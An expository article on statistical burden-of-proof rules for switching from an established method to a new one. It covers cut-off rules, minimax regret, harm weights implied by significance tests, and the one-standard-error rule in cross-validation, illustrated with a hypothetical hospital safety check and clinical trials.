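# Burden-of-proof rules for replacing a cautious default with a stronger method

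## The choice between a default and a challenger

A burden-of-proof rule sets how strong the evidence for a new method must be before it replaces an established one. The choice comes up wherever people already have something that works tolerably well, such as a standard drug, a safety procedure or a public programme. The established method, or *default*, has a long record and stays in use unless the evidence meets the required standard. The proposed replacement, or *challenger*, has usually looked better in a trial or two, and luck may account for part of that result. Decision-makers risk adopting a challenger that is actually worse, or keeping the default when the challenger is better. A stricter rule reduces the first risk but increases the second.

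The most familiar rule comes from medicine. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (Manski, 2026) describes how researchers treat standard care as the status quo, test whether a new treatment is better, and recommend a change only if the test rejects the hypothesis that it is not. The US Food and Drug Administration uses the same kind of test to approve drugs. In *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, Manski observes that institutions for collective decisions, well beyond medicine, often give the status quo a privileged position. This deference may have benefits, but he notes that a society that defers may never learn what the innovations could do.

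These rules are based on statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald developed in works published in 1939 and 1950. Wald proposed judging a rule before seeing the data, by how well its decisions would turn out across all the samples that might be drawn. The economist Charles Manski applied this approach to choosing treatments from trial data in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (2004), and most later work on the subject starts from that paper.

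### The model

Let the true effect, Δ, be how much better the challenger is than the default, in whatever units matter, such as lives, money or errors avoided. If the challenger is worse, Δ is negative. Only the difference counts, so the model sets the default's value to zero. It also treats the default's value as known. Manski and Tetenov (2007) explain why in *Admissible treatment rules for a risk-averse planner with experimental data*: long use may have made the old treatment's properties well understood, while a single trial may be the only source of information on the new one.

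The trial gives only an estimate of Δ, X, which follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on Δ. The *standard error*, s, is the typical size of the random error in X. If the same trial were repeated many times, about two thirds of the estimates would fall within one standard error of Δ, and about 95% within 1.96 standard errors. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, use the same model for policy decisions. They justify the normal distribution by the central limit theorem, which says that averages over many independent observations are close to normal even when single observations are not. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many observations.

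In a hypothetical example, a hospital runs a check that catches a dangerous error before it reaches the patient, and years of records show how often the check succeeds. A supplier offers a new check. In a trial, it catches an estimated X = 1.2 more cases per 10,000 patients than the old one, with a standard error of s = 1.0.

A standard error of that size is realistic for rare events. Suppose both checks catch about 20 cases per 10,000 patients. A trial of the new check on 200,000 patients would then find about 400 cases, with a standard error of about 20 (the square root of 400), or 1 case per 10,000 patients. That is nearly as large as the apparent improvement. If the hospital had no records on the old check, it would have to measure both, and with 200,000 patients for each, the standard error of the difference would rise to about 1.4 cases per 10,000.

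### Five rules and one estimate

The simplest rule is to adopt whichever method did better in the data, however small the margin. Manski and others call it the *empirical success rule*. Since 1.2 is above zero, the hospital switches.

A *one-sided test* requires stronger evidence. The tester assumes that the challenger is no better than the default (Δ ≤ 0) and rejects that hypothesis only if chance would rarely produce so high an estimate under it. "Rarely" conventionally means at most 5% of the time, or 2.5% under a stricter standard. If Δ were exactly zero, X would exceed 1.645 standard errors in 5% of trials and 1.96 in 2.5%, so these are the thresholds for switching. The hospital's estimate is 1.2 standard errors above zero, and a new check exactly as good as the old one would score at least that high about 11.5% of the time. The hospital therefore keeps the old check at either level.

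A *confidence bound* turns the same calculation into a pessimistic estimate, X minus 1.96 standard errors, which lies below the true effect in 97.5% of repeated trials. For the hospital it is 1.2 − 1.96 = −0.76, so the data are compatible with the new check missing 0.76 more cases per 10,000 than the old one. The lower bound is above zero exactly when the result passes the 2.5% test.

A *non-inferiority test* compares the same bound with the non-inferiority margin, M, which is the loss that the decision maker has agreed in advance to tolerate. The choice of M needs its own justification. If the hospital can accept up to 1 more missed case per 10,000, perhaps because the new check is quicker, then M = 1. The bound of −0.76 is above −1, so the hospital switches.

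The *one-standard-error rule*, finally, requires the estimate to exceed zero by at least one standard error. Here 1.2 exceeds 1.0 and the hospital switches.

| Rule | Switch if | Cut-off t when s = 1.0 | Decision at X = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical success | X > 0 | 0 | Switch |
| Non-inferiority test, M = 1 | X − 1.96s > −1 | 0.96 | Switch |
| One-standard-error rule | X > s | 1 | Switch |
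| One-sided test at 5% | X − 1.645s > 0 | 1.645 | Keep the default |
| One-sided test at 2.5% | X − 1.96s > 0 | 1.96 | Keep the default |

These rules use different terms, but under each of them one switches if X exceeds t standard errors, where t is the *cut-off*. Moving the margin M to the other side of the inequality puts the non-inferiority test in this form, with t = 1.96 − M/s, where s is the standard error. So if two committees agree on the hospital's data but not on the decision, they disagree about t.

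### Why cut-off rules are enough

Manski (2019), in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, points out that any rule for choosing between two options divides the possible data into two regions, one for each option, and the boundary need not be a single number. For example, a hospital might switch only when the estimated improvement is between zero and two standard errors, because it considers larger estimates too good to be true.

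Within the model, that rule is a mistake whatever the true effect, because a plain cut-off adopts the new check more often when it is better and less often when it is worse. If Δ = 0, the wary hospital switches 47.7% of the time, as does a hospital with a plain cut-off of about 0.06 standard errors. If the new check is better by two standard errors, the wary hospital still switches only 47.7% of the time, because half of the estimates land above its window, while the hospital with the plain cut-off switches 97% of the time. If the new check is worse by one standard error, the wary hospital switches 15.7% of the time and the other 14.5%.

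The same construction works against any rule without a single cut-off. For any such rule, there is a cut-off rule that switches equally often when Δ = 0. As Δ rises, high estimates become more likely relative to low ones (the monotone likelihood ratio property), so moving the "switch" region to the top of the scale raises the chance of adoption for every positive Δ and lowers it for every negative Δ. *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio* (Karlin and Rubin, 1956) proves the general result, which covers the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) states it for the model used here. Any rule of another form is *dominated* by some cut-off rule, which does at least as well for every Δ and better for some.

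The result depends on two conditions. First, loss must be linear in Δ, so that an effect twice as large matters twice as much. Manski and Tetenov (2007) show that for a risk-averse planner, a cut-off rule can be worse than one that gives the new treatment to only part of the population. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2022), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, reach a similar conclusion when large mistakes count more than in proportion to their size. Second, the trial must measure the right quantity. If the evidence comes from another country or another kind of patient, even a perfect estimate may leave the sign of Δ open. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that in that situation no rule dominates another, even an eccentric one. The wary hospital's suspicion of results that are too good is a doubt about this second condition, because it questions whether the estimates centre on Δ at all.

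Karlin and Rubin's theorem narrows the choice to cut-off rules but does not determine the cut-off t. Manski notes in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* that the remaining rules include "never switch" (an infinitely high cut-off), "always switch" (an infinitely low one), empirical success and the conventional tests. Choosing among them requires a standard for comparing rules when Δ is unknown.

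### From worst-case loss to regret

A cautious person might consider the worst that could happen under each rule and choose the rule whose worst case is least bad. In the model, that rule is "never switch". Never switching gives a result of zero, the value of the default, whatever Δ is. Any rule with a finite cut-off has some chance, however small, of adopting a harmful challenger, so its expected result is below zero for some negative Δ. The choice doesn't depend on the size of the trial or its result, so the hospital would keep its old check even if the new one had caught 50 more cases per 10,000.

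The statistician Leonard Savage objected to this criterion in 1951, calling it "ultra-pessimistic" and complaining that under it "no amount of relevant experimentation should deter the actor" from behaving as if in complete ignorance. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that the problem persists in a much wider class of decisions. It arises because plain loss is measured only relative to the default, so keeping the old check counts as zero loss even when the new one would have saved many patients.

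*Regret* counts the forgone gain. It is the difference between the result of the choice made and the result of the choice one would have made knowing Δ. A correct decision has no regret, and a wrong one has regret equal to the size of the effect:

| | True effect negative | True effect positive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the challenger | Wrong-switch regret: the size of Δ | 0 |
| Keep the default | 0 | Missed-improvement regret: Δ |

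Researchers also call the two kinds of regret Type I and Type II, after the two errors in hypothesis testing. The analogy is loose, because a test controls only how often an error occurs, while regret also depends on how large the resulting loss is.

Before the trial, nobody knows which way the random error will fall. *Mean regret* averages over it for a given Δ, and in a choice between two options it is simply the probability of the wrong decision times the size of the effect. For a cut-off t, Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, gives formulas that in the present notation read

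- mean regret = |Δ| × Φ(Δ/s − t) if Δ is negative,
- mean regret = Δ × Φ(t − Δ/s) if Δ is positive,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard error 1 falls below z. Suppose that the new check in fact misses 1 more case per 10,000. Under the empirical success rule the hospital adopts it by mistake 16% of the time, for a mean regret of 0.16 cases per 10,000, and under the 5% test the figure is 0.004. If instead the new check catches 1 case more, mean regret is again 0.16 under empirical success, but 0.74 under the test, because the hospital then turns down the better check in about three trials out of four.

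Since Δ is unknown, a rule needs a single score across all possible values of Δ. *Worst-case mean regret* is the largest mean regret over every Δ that the decision maker considers possible, and a *minimax-regret rule* minimizes it. Manski (2019) illustrates the calculation with a hypothetical cancer. Patients on the standard treatment live one year on average, and an innovation will give them either a third of a year or five years. A conventional test adopts an inferior innovation 5% of the time and rejects a superior one 20% of the time. If the innovation is inferior, mean regret is 0.05 × 2/3, or about 0.03 years. If it is superior, mean regret is 0.20 × 4, or 0.8 years, which is the worst case. Exchanging the two error rates lowers the worst case to 0.2 years. Doctors who minimized worst-case loss instead of worst-case regret would refuse the innovation whatever the trial found, because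 it might shorten survival by eight months, even though it might add four years.

In the normal model, the empirical success rule has its largest mean regret, 0.17 standard errors, when the effect is about 0.75 standard errors in either direction, where the chance of a mistake is 23%. Regret is lower for much smaller effects because mistakes do little harm, and for much larger effects because mistakes are rare. Raising t above zero lowers the worst wrong-switch regret but raises the worst missed-improvement regret, and lowering t does the reverse. When the range of possible effects is symmetric and wide enough (Epanomeritakis and Viviano require at least 0.76 standard errors each way), the two worst cases are equal at t = 0, so empirical success is the minimax-regret rule. For the hospital, its worst-case mean regret is 0.17 cases per 10,000 patients.

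This result puts no special burden of proof on the challenger because it assumes that a case lost through a wrong switch is no worse than one lost through a missed improvement. Someone who disagrees can multiply the regret from a wrong switch by a *harm weight*, K, as Tetenov (2012) does in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*. A K above 1 raises the cut-off above zero.

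The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that regret can violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Because regret compares each option with the best one available, adding a third check to the hospital's list could reverse its preference between the first two, even if nobody would ever choose the third. The main alternative is the Bayesian approach, in which the decision maker assigns a probability to each Δ and minimises average loss under those probabilities. Manski accepts this approach where people can state such probabilities credibly, but he doubts that they often can and notes that statisticians have never agreed on a default set of probabilities. He favours regret because it measures how far a rule can fall short of the best decision when the truth is unknown.

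Mean regret is a property of the procedure, and Opocher stresses that it does not show a policymaker what recommendation a particular sample will produce. If the new check is worse by 0.75 cases per 10,000, a hospital that uses a cut-off rule loses either nothing or the full 0.75, never an average such as 0.17. *Tail regret* measures the loss in unlucky draws, for example by the 95th percentile of regret, the level that regret exceeds in no more than 5% of trials. Manski and Tetenov (2014), in *The Quantile Performance of Statistical Treatment Rules Using Hypothesis Tests*, show that such measures move in a single step as the chance of a mistake changes. With a true effect of −0.75, the hospital errs in 23% of trials under empirical success, so the 95th percentile is 0.75. Under the 5% test, it errs in under 1% of trials, so the 95th percentile is zero.

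## Significance tests and unequal weights on errors

A cut-off above zero makes sense if a wrong switch is worse than a missed improvement of the same size. Conversely, given a familiar significance test, one can work out how much worse its users must think a wrong switch is. The answer depends on how they measure the loss from a mistake.

### A fixed penalty for each error

The simplest method charges K points for every wrong switch and 1 point for every missed improvement, whatever the size of the effect. Suppose the hospital uses a 5% test and the new check is very slightly worse than the old one. The hospital adopts it in 5% of trials, for an average penalty of 0.05 × K. If the new check is very slightly better, the hospital keeps the old one in 95% of trials, for an average penalty of 0.95. Effects further from zero bring smaller average penalties, because mistakes are then rarer. Raising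 the cut-off lowers the first penalty and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. For a test with level α, that happens when K × α = 1 − α, or

α = 1/(K + 1).

A 5% test therefore corresponds to K = 19, a 2.5% test to K = 39 and a 1% test to K = 99. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, considers 19 and 99 rather large for many problems. He also objects that this loss ignores how bad a mistake is. A new check that missed one extra case in ten million patients would count as much as one that missed 20 extra per 10,000.

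### Weighting errors by their size

Regret avoids this objection because it grows with the size of the effect. In *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, Tetenov multiplies wrong-switch regret by the harm weight K and looks for the cut-off that minimizes the larger of the two worst-case regrets.

Measured in standard errors (s = 1), the mean regret from missing an improvement of size Δ is Δ × Φ(t − Δ), and the mean regret from switching to a method that is worse by Δ is Δ × Φ(−t − Δ). As Δ grows, each product rises from zero to a peak and then falls. The missed-improvement peak is where Φ(t − Δ) = Δ × φ(t − Δ), with φ the height of the normal curve. This equation has no closed-form solution but is easy to solve numerically.

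For the 5% test (t = 1.645), missed-improvement regret peaks when the new check catches 1.46 more cases per 10,000. The hospital then keeps the old check in 57% of trials, for a mean regret of 0.837 cases. Wrong-switch regret peaks when the new check misses 0.41 more cases. The hospital then switches in 2% of trials, for a mean regret of 0.0082. The test is the best rule for someone whose K makes the two worst cases equal, so K = 0.837/0.0082, or about 102. The same calculation for other cut-offs gives this table, with regret in standard errors:

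| Cut-off t | One-sided test level | Worst missed-improvement regret | Worst wrong-switch regret | Implied K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.170 | 0.170 | 1 |
| 0.41 | 34% | 0.281 | 0.094 | 3 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.507 | 0.033 | 15 |
| 1.645 | 5% | 0.837 | 0.0082 | 102 |
| 1.96 | 2.5% | 1.03 | 0.0037 | 280 |
| 2.326 | 1% | 1.26 | 0.0013 | 970 |

Tetenov reports the same values of K for the 34%, 5% and 1% tests. He uses K = 3 as an example of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, and concludes that loss aversion cannot easily explain the conventional significance levels. The hospital's estimate was 1.2 standard errors above zero. A cut-off of 1.2 corresponds to a K of about 27, so the hospital should keep the old check only if it considers a case lost through a wrong switch at least about 27 times as bad as one lost through a missed improvement.

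Both regrets are proportional to the standard error, so their ratio depends only on t. A 5% test therefore implies the same K in a trial of 200 patients as in one of 200,000.

The table also shows that, for someone who weighs the two errors equally, the worst-case mean regret of the 5% test is about five times that of the empirical success rule. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a hospital that uses the 5% test needs about 24 times as many patients to match that rule's worst case. In the example, that means 4.8 million patients instead of 200,000.

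### Why one test can imply 4, 19 or 102

If the penalty for an error doesn't depend on its size, the worst cases are true effects close to zero, where the 5% test misses an improvement 95% of the time and switches wrongly 5% of the time, a ratio of 19. If the penalty grows with the size of the error, errors near zero matter very little, and the worst cases are further from zero. There, the test is 29 times as likely to miss an improvement as to switch wrongly, and the missed improvement is 3.5 times as large as the harm from a wrong switch. Multiplying the two gives a ratio of 102.

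A third method gives a much smaller number. Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice*, start from the way researchers plan trials. Before collecting data, researchers name the smallest effect they consider worth detecting, then choose a sample large enough for the test to detect an effect of that size at least 80% of the time. They thus accept a 5% chance of a false positive and a 20% chance of missing a real effect of that size, as if a false positive were four times as bad.

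This ratio is low because it ignores the loss from missing any improvement smaller than the chosen effect. With a standard error of 1, a 5% test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2.49, so the hospital would count no loss if it turned down a new check that caught 2 more cases per 10,000. It would also ignore the improvement of 1.46 cases, the worst case in the previous calculation.

The figure of 102 depends on looking at worst cases, but averaging gives a similar answer. Suppose that before the trial the hospital considered every effect size equally likely, and that the estimate was then 1.645 standard errors above zero. The true effect would then follow a normal distribution centred on the estimate. The average gain from switching, with harmful effects counted as zero, is 1.67 standard errors, and the average loss, with beneficial effects counted as zero, is 0.021. The hospital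 would be indifferent only if K were about 80.

The size-weighted figures matter for the hospital's decision because its patients gain or lose cases in proportion to the true effect. A committee that believes a case lost through a wrong switch is 4 times as bad as one lost through a missed improvement should use a cut-off of about 0.52, which is a 30% test. If it believes such a case is 19 times as bad, it should use a cut-off of about 1.08, which is a 14% test.

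### Sceptical beliefs in place of unequal weights

A cautious hospital may also set a high cut-off because it expects most new checks to be worse than the old one. A Bayesian would express that expectation as a *prior*, the probabilities assigned to Δ before the trial. This prior could be normal with mean −m and variance v, where m is how much worse the hospital expects the new check to be and v measures how unsure the hospital is.

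After the trial, the hospital's best guess at Δ is a weighted average of the estimate X and the prior mean −m. The weights are 1/s² for the estimate and 1/v for the prior mean, so whichever is more precise counts for more. The hospital should switch if this average is above zero, which happens when

X > m × s²/v.

Dividing both sides by s gives the cut-off in standard errors, t = m × s/v. It falls as the trial grows, because better evidence outweighs the hospital's doubts, whereas the cut-off of a 5% test stays at 1.645. Suppose the hospital expects the new check to miss 0.5 more cases per 10,000 (m = 0.5), with v = 1. It then gives the new check a 31% chance of being better, and the two rules compare as follows:

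| Patients in the trial | Standard error s | Sceptical prior: switch if X exceeds | In standard errors | 5% test: switch if X exceeds | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 1.645 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.645 |
| 800,000 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.645 |

The formula also gives the prior that a user of the 5% test would have to hold. If v = 1 and the trial has 200,000 patients, that prior gives the new check a 5% chance of being better. With 800,000 patients, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,000. A hospital that uses the same test for both trials therefore acts as if it began the larger trial with a lower opinion of the new check.

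The weakness of this approach is that someone must supply m and v. Manski quotes the statistician James Berger's warning that a Bayesian analysis can be "terrible in a practical sense" if the prior is inappropriate. A hospital with records of many earlier proposals could estimate m and v from them, but a hospital assessing its first new check would have no such records.

### The case against tests as decision rules

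Manski and Tetenov objected in 2016 to using hypothesis tests to choose treatments, and Manski repeats their objections in his critique of clinical research. The tests don't account for how large the loss from an error would be. They conventionally allow a 5% chance of a Type I error and a 10–20% chance of a Type II error, and the theory of hypothesis testing doesn't justify the difference. The standard theory also covers only two treatments, while many trials compare several.

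Manski adds that a trial usually tests a single "primary" outcome. Trials of the anticoagulant warfarin in patients with an irregular heartbeat took stroke as the primary outcome and treated major bleeding as secondary, although both matter to the patient. A test on strokes alone can therefore be perfectly calibrated for a Δ that wrongly leaves out bleeding.

Test conventions also affect the size of trials. The MSLT-II trial enrolled 1,939 melanoma patients to compare surgical removal of the lymph nodes with observation. Its investigators considered a difference of 5 percentage points in survival meaningful and accepted a 17% chance of missing it, which amounts to accepting a mean regret of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. Manski and Tetenov calculated that 488 patients would have been enough to keep mean regret within that limit, assuming that the surgery's main side effect, a chronic swelling, reduces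 a patient's welfare by a fifth.

Manski's strongest example is an early Covid-19 trial in China of the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir. Within 28 days, 19 of the 99 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 25 of the 100 on standard care. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a death rate 17.3 percentage points lower with the drugs to one 5.7 points higher, and the investigators concluded that they had observed no benefit. US treatment guidelines described the trial's findings as negative. Manski accepts that a burden of proof may be reasonable when standard care is known to work well, but he argues that no such care existed for Covid-19 in early 2020.

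The estimated reduction in deaths was about one standard error. By the table above, a doctor who looked only at deaths and refused the drugs on this evidence would weigh harm from the drugs about 15 times as heavily as harm from withholding them. Studying the design of Covid-19 trials, Manski and Tetenov found that the empirical success rule gives results much closer to optimal than rules based on tests. Here, though, the cautious decision turned out well. The RECOVERY trial in Britain, with about 5,000 patients, later found that the drug pair did not reduce deaths. That outcome is weak evidence about the right K, because a strict rule blocks useful treatments as well as useless ones, and a treatment that doctors have dropped may never get a second trial.

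A decision-maker who imposes no burden of proof can still turn down a promising programme. Yata (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, derives an exact minimax-regret rule for cases where even perfect data might not settle the sign of Δ. He applies it to a school-building programme in Burkina Faso, where the government scored 293 villages and built schools in the 132 that ranked highest. Yata asks whether to extend the programme to the top fifth of the villages that missed out. The data show the effect of a school only for villages near the cutoff, so he assumes a limit on how fast enrolment can change with a village's score. Under his rule, the extension is not cost-effective for any plausible value of that limit.

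*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) compares two rules that start from the same confidence interval for Δ, running from L to U. The test leads to adoption of the policy only if L is above zero. The regret rule selects whichever option has the smaller worst regret, which is −L for adopting and U for refusing. Whenever the test leads to adoption, the regret rule does too, but the regret rule can also lead to adoption when the test does not. If unlimited data would still leave both signs of Δ possible, a valid test will rarely or never allow a switch, however large the trial.

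A harm weight fits naturally into this comparison. If the hospital counts the regret from adopting K times, it should switch when U exceeds K × (−L). For an ordinary 95% interval, X ± 1.96 standard errors, this works out to a cut-off of

t = 1.96 × (K − 1)/(K + 1).

The cut-off is zero when K = 1 and 0.98 when K = 3. It reaches 1.96, the cut-off for the 2.5% test, only when K is infinite. That test uses only the lower end of the interval, so it gives no weight to possible gains, however large.

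### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science reached a similar conclusion before most of this work. *Inductive risk* is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a scientific hypothesis. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that, since evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, people rightly require more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science.

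*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) connects this argument to treatment choice. It quotes the philosopher Carl Hempel, who wrote in 1965 that the problem of finding adequate acceptance rules has "no clear meaning" until someone assigns values to the possible outcomes. The harm weight K is such a value. When a medical journal uses 5% as the standard for a positive result, and doctors treat a positive result as a reason to prescribe, the journal has in effect chosen K = 102 for their patients.

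Manski disagrees with Rudner and Hempel's assumption that a scientist must accept or reject each hypothesis. He argues that a decision-maker can choose a treatment without accepting any hypothesis about which one is better. For example, a doctor who follows the empirical success rule may prescribe the new drug while thinking it only slightly more likely to be the better one. Manski also favours a division of labour common in welfare economics. The economist Paul Samuelson held that society should decide what counts as a good outcome and the researcher should then work out what follows. In the present model, X and s come from the trial, and the public or its representatives should supply K.

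A sceptical prior can lead to the same cut-off as unequal weights on errors. One committee might insist on 1.645 because it weighs harm 102 times as heavily, and another because it gives the new check only a 5% chance of being better. The first committee's reason is a value judgement, while the second's is a factual claim that records of earlier proposals could support or refute.

### The case for tests

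Armstrong and colleagues reject the charge that tests have no basis in decision theory. Wald himself treated tests as a special case of his framework. The level of a test is the worst-case average loss when every wrong switch counts as a loss of one point. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson justified tests in 1933 on openly practical grounds, arguing that a person who follows such a rule will not, over many uses, "be too often wrong". If someone accepts a limit on the chance of a wrong switch, Karlin and Rubin's theorem shows that the one-sided test is the best choice within that limit. Critics therefore have to argue against the limit itself, or against counting errors without regard to size. Armstrong and colleagues take no strong position on those disputes.

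Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics defends minimax rules by imagining a group of specialists who hold different priors but must act together. Each member judges a decision rule by its average loss under their own prior. If the group includes every possible prior, the largest average loss that any member expects equals the rule's worst-case loss. A minimax rule therefore keeps the most pessimistic member's expected loss as small as possible. Savage thought that if this loss was small enough, no member would consider the rule a serious mistake.

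Armstrong and colleagues apply the idea to a standard trial. Some specialists are convinced that the treatment does nothing, and others that it works. They agree on a penalty of 1 for wrongly announcing a benefit and 1/4 for missing an effect large enough to be worth detecting. Under those penalties, the minimax rule is the 5% test. The agreement has to be binding, because specialists whose firm beliefs are contradicted by the results will want to withdraw. Researchers can make this commitment more credible by publishing their analysis plan before collecting data or submitting it to a journal in advance.

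Savage's argument is a good reason to fix the rule before seeing the data, but it supports a 5% level only for a group that already accepts those penalties. Armstrong and colleagues note that the same reasoning applies to regret. Specialists who count lost cases equally, regardless of which error caused them, would agree in advance on a cut-off of zero.

Official guidance for drug trials is also less rigid than the critics suggest. Manski and Tetenov (2014) quote an international guideline that sets the significance level at 5% or less by convention. Under the guideline, the choice may depend on how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand and on the intended impact of the results, and other levels may be acceptable or even preferable. A regulator could therefore vary the cut-off with its beliefs and the harm at stake. Tetenov defends strict levels on different grounds, arguing that they deter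 companies from testing products they know to be useless.

Some statisticians would avoid the dispute by leaving the decision to the reader. R. A. Fisher, who did much to popularize significance tests, objected to treating scientific inference as a rule for action and described the purpose of statistics as the reduction of data. Armstrong and colleagues discuss similar recent work, in which researchers report a summary and each reader combines it with their own prior and losses. In the hospital's case, the report would give X = 1.2 and s = 1.0, and a committee with K = 3 would switch while one with K = 100 would not. This works when each hospital decides for itself, but a regulator that must approve or refuse the new check for every hospital still has to choose one cut-off.

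## The one-standard-error rule

The one-standard-error rule uses a cut-off of one standard error, which is a lighter burden of proof than the 5% test and corresponds to a harm weight of about 15 instead of 102. Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone proposed it in their 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees*, and it is now a standard way to choose between prediction models in statistics and machine learning. The default is a simple model, and the challenger is a more complicated one that predicted better in a test.

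### Cross-validation and the original rule

Breiman and his colleagues studied decision trees, which predict an outcome through a series of questions, such as whether a patient is over 65. A tree with more questions fits past data more closely, but some of the questions may reflect chance patterns that will not recur, a problem called overfitting. To detect it, statisticians test a model on data not used to fit it.

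The usual method is *cross-validation*. A researcher divides the data into equal parts called folds, fits the model to all but one, and measures its error on the fold left out. She repeats this until every fold has been left out once, then averages the errors to get the model's score. *Cross validation for model selection* (Yates, Aandahl and colleagues, 2022) describes the variants. Five or ten folds are common, and at the extreme each fold is a single observation.

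The simplest way to choose a model is to take the one with the lowest average error. Under the one-standard-error rule, the researcher takes three further steps:

1. She computes the standard error of the lowest score, which is the standard deviation of that model's fold errors divided by the square root of the number of folds.
2. She adds it to the lowest score to get a limit.
3. She chooses the simplest model whose score is within the limit.

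Suppose the hospital wants to predict which patients will need to return within a month. A simple model uses 4 facts about each patient and a flexible one uses 40. This table gives the percentage of wrong predictions in each of five folds:

| | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 20 | 24 | 18 | 26 | 22 | 22 |
| Flexible model | 19 | 23 | 18 | 24 | 21 | 21 |
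| Difference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The flexible model has the lower average error. Its fold errors have a standard deviation of 2.55, which gives a standard error of 1.14 and a limit of 22.14%. The simple model has an average error of 22%, which is within the limit, so the hospital keeps it.

The simple model is the cautious choice because a flexible model has more ways to fit chance patterns, and the scores used to detect this are noisy. Yates, Richards and Brook (2021), in *Parsimonious model selection using information theory*, argue that this noise is the main cause of overfitting. According to *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022), Breiman and his colleagues reported that the rule reduced the instability of their trees and helped them find the simplest tree whose error was comparable to the lowest.

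"Simplest" needs a definition when a model has more than one setting. *Correlated Random Coefficient Distributions in Linear Panel Models* (2026) applies the rule to an economics estimation problem where small errors in the data can produce large errors in the answer. From the candidates within the limit, it selects those with the most smoothing and, if several remain, the one with the fewest terms.

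### Paired and unpaired standard errors

Both models in the example do badly on the fourth fold and well on the third, probably because some folds contain patients who are harder to predict. This variation accounts for most of the flexible model's standard error, but it has no bearing on which model is better. A *paired* comparison removes it by using the differences in the last row of the table, which average 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.71 and a standard error of 0.32. The flexible model is ahead by about 3.2 paired standard errors, so a hospital that requires one paired standard error will switch. The original rule also requires one standard error, but here it leads to the opposite decision.

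How far apart the versions are depends on the correlation between the two models' scores. If each score has a standard error of s and their correlation is r, the difference between them has a standard error of

s × √(2(1 − r)).

One ordinary standard error therefore equals 1/√(2(1 − r)) paired ones, and this number is the cut-off t that a user of the original rule applies to the difference between the models:

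| Correlation r | Standard error of the difference | Cut-off t under the original rule | One-sided test level | Implied harm weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41s | 0.71 | 24% | 7 |
| 0.5 | 1.00s | 1.00 | 16% | 15 |
| 0.9 | 0.45s | 2.24 | 1.3% | 700 |
| 0.95 | 0.32s | 3.16 | 0.08% | 23,000 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the original rule is stricter than a conventional 2.5% test. Two models tested on the same observations tend to make many of the same mistakes, so the lower rows are often the realistic ones. The harm weight of 15 applies to the original rule only if the correlation is 0.5.

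*Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection* (Wager, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to prefer the paired version. Wager shows that in large samples the main part of the error in a cross-validation score doesn't depend on the model, so it cancels in a comparison of two models. Cross-validation can then reliably identify the better model even though it is uninformative about the expected error of either one. The original rule still counts the shared error against the challenger.

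The effect of this extra noise can grow with the amount of data. In *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation*, Fritsch, Walton and colleagues (2025) fit models to nuclear measurements and have to decide how many resonances the data contain. A resonance is an energy at which a nucleus is unusually likely to interact with a neutron. Walton had earlier found that the original rule left out more real resonances as the number of data points rose. This is probably because good models make increasingly similar predictions as data accumulate, so the correlation approaches 1 and the cut-off in the table keeps rising. Fritsch and colleagues switched to the paired version, which Yates, Richards and Brook had proposed. With a cut-off of 1.0, it gave an excellent estimate of the true number of resonances, especially at lower energies, while the original rule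 gave far too few. They chose 1.0 because it worked well on their data, and they note that nothing is fundamentally special about that value.

Some researchers make the original rule even stricter. *Regularized Reduced Rank Regression for mixed predictor and response variables* (2025) sets the limit at k ordinary standard errors above the lowest score, where k can be 1, 2, 3 or more, to obtain models with fewer predictors. At a correlation of 0.9, k = 2 amounts to about 4.5 paired standard errors. If two models were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance about four times in a million.

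### How accurate the standard error is

Both versions of the rule require an estimate of the standard error. The usual formula assumes that the fold errors are independent, which is not quite true because the training sets overlap. With ten folds, any two training sets share eight-ninths of their data. *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (Chen and Yang, 2021) proves that the formula is still accurate in large samples if the fitted model approaches the truth quickly enough, as a regression with few terms does. For methods that approach it more slowly, the fold errors can remain strongly dependent.

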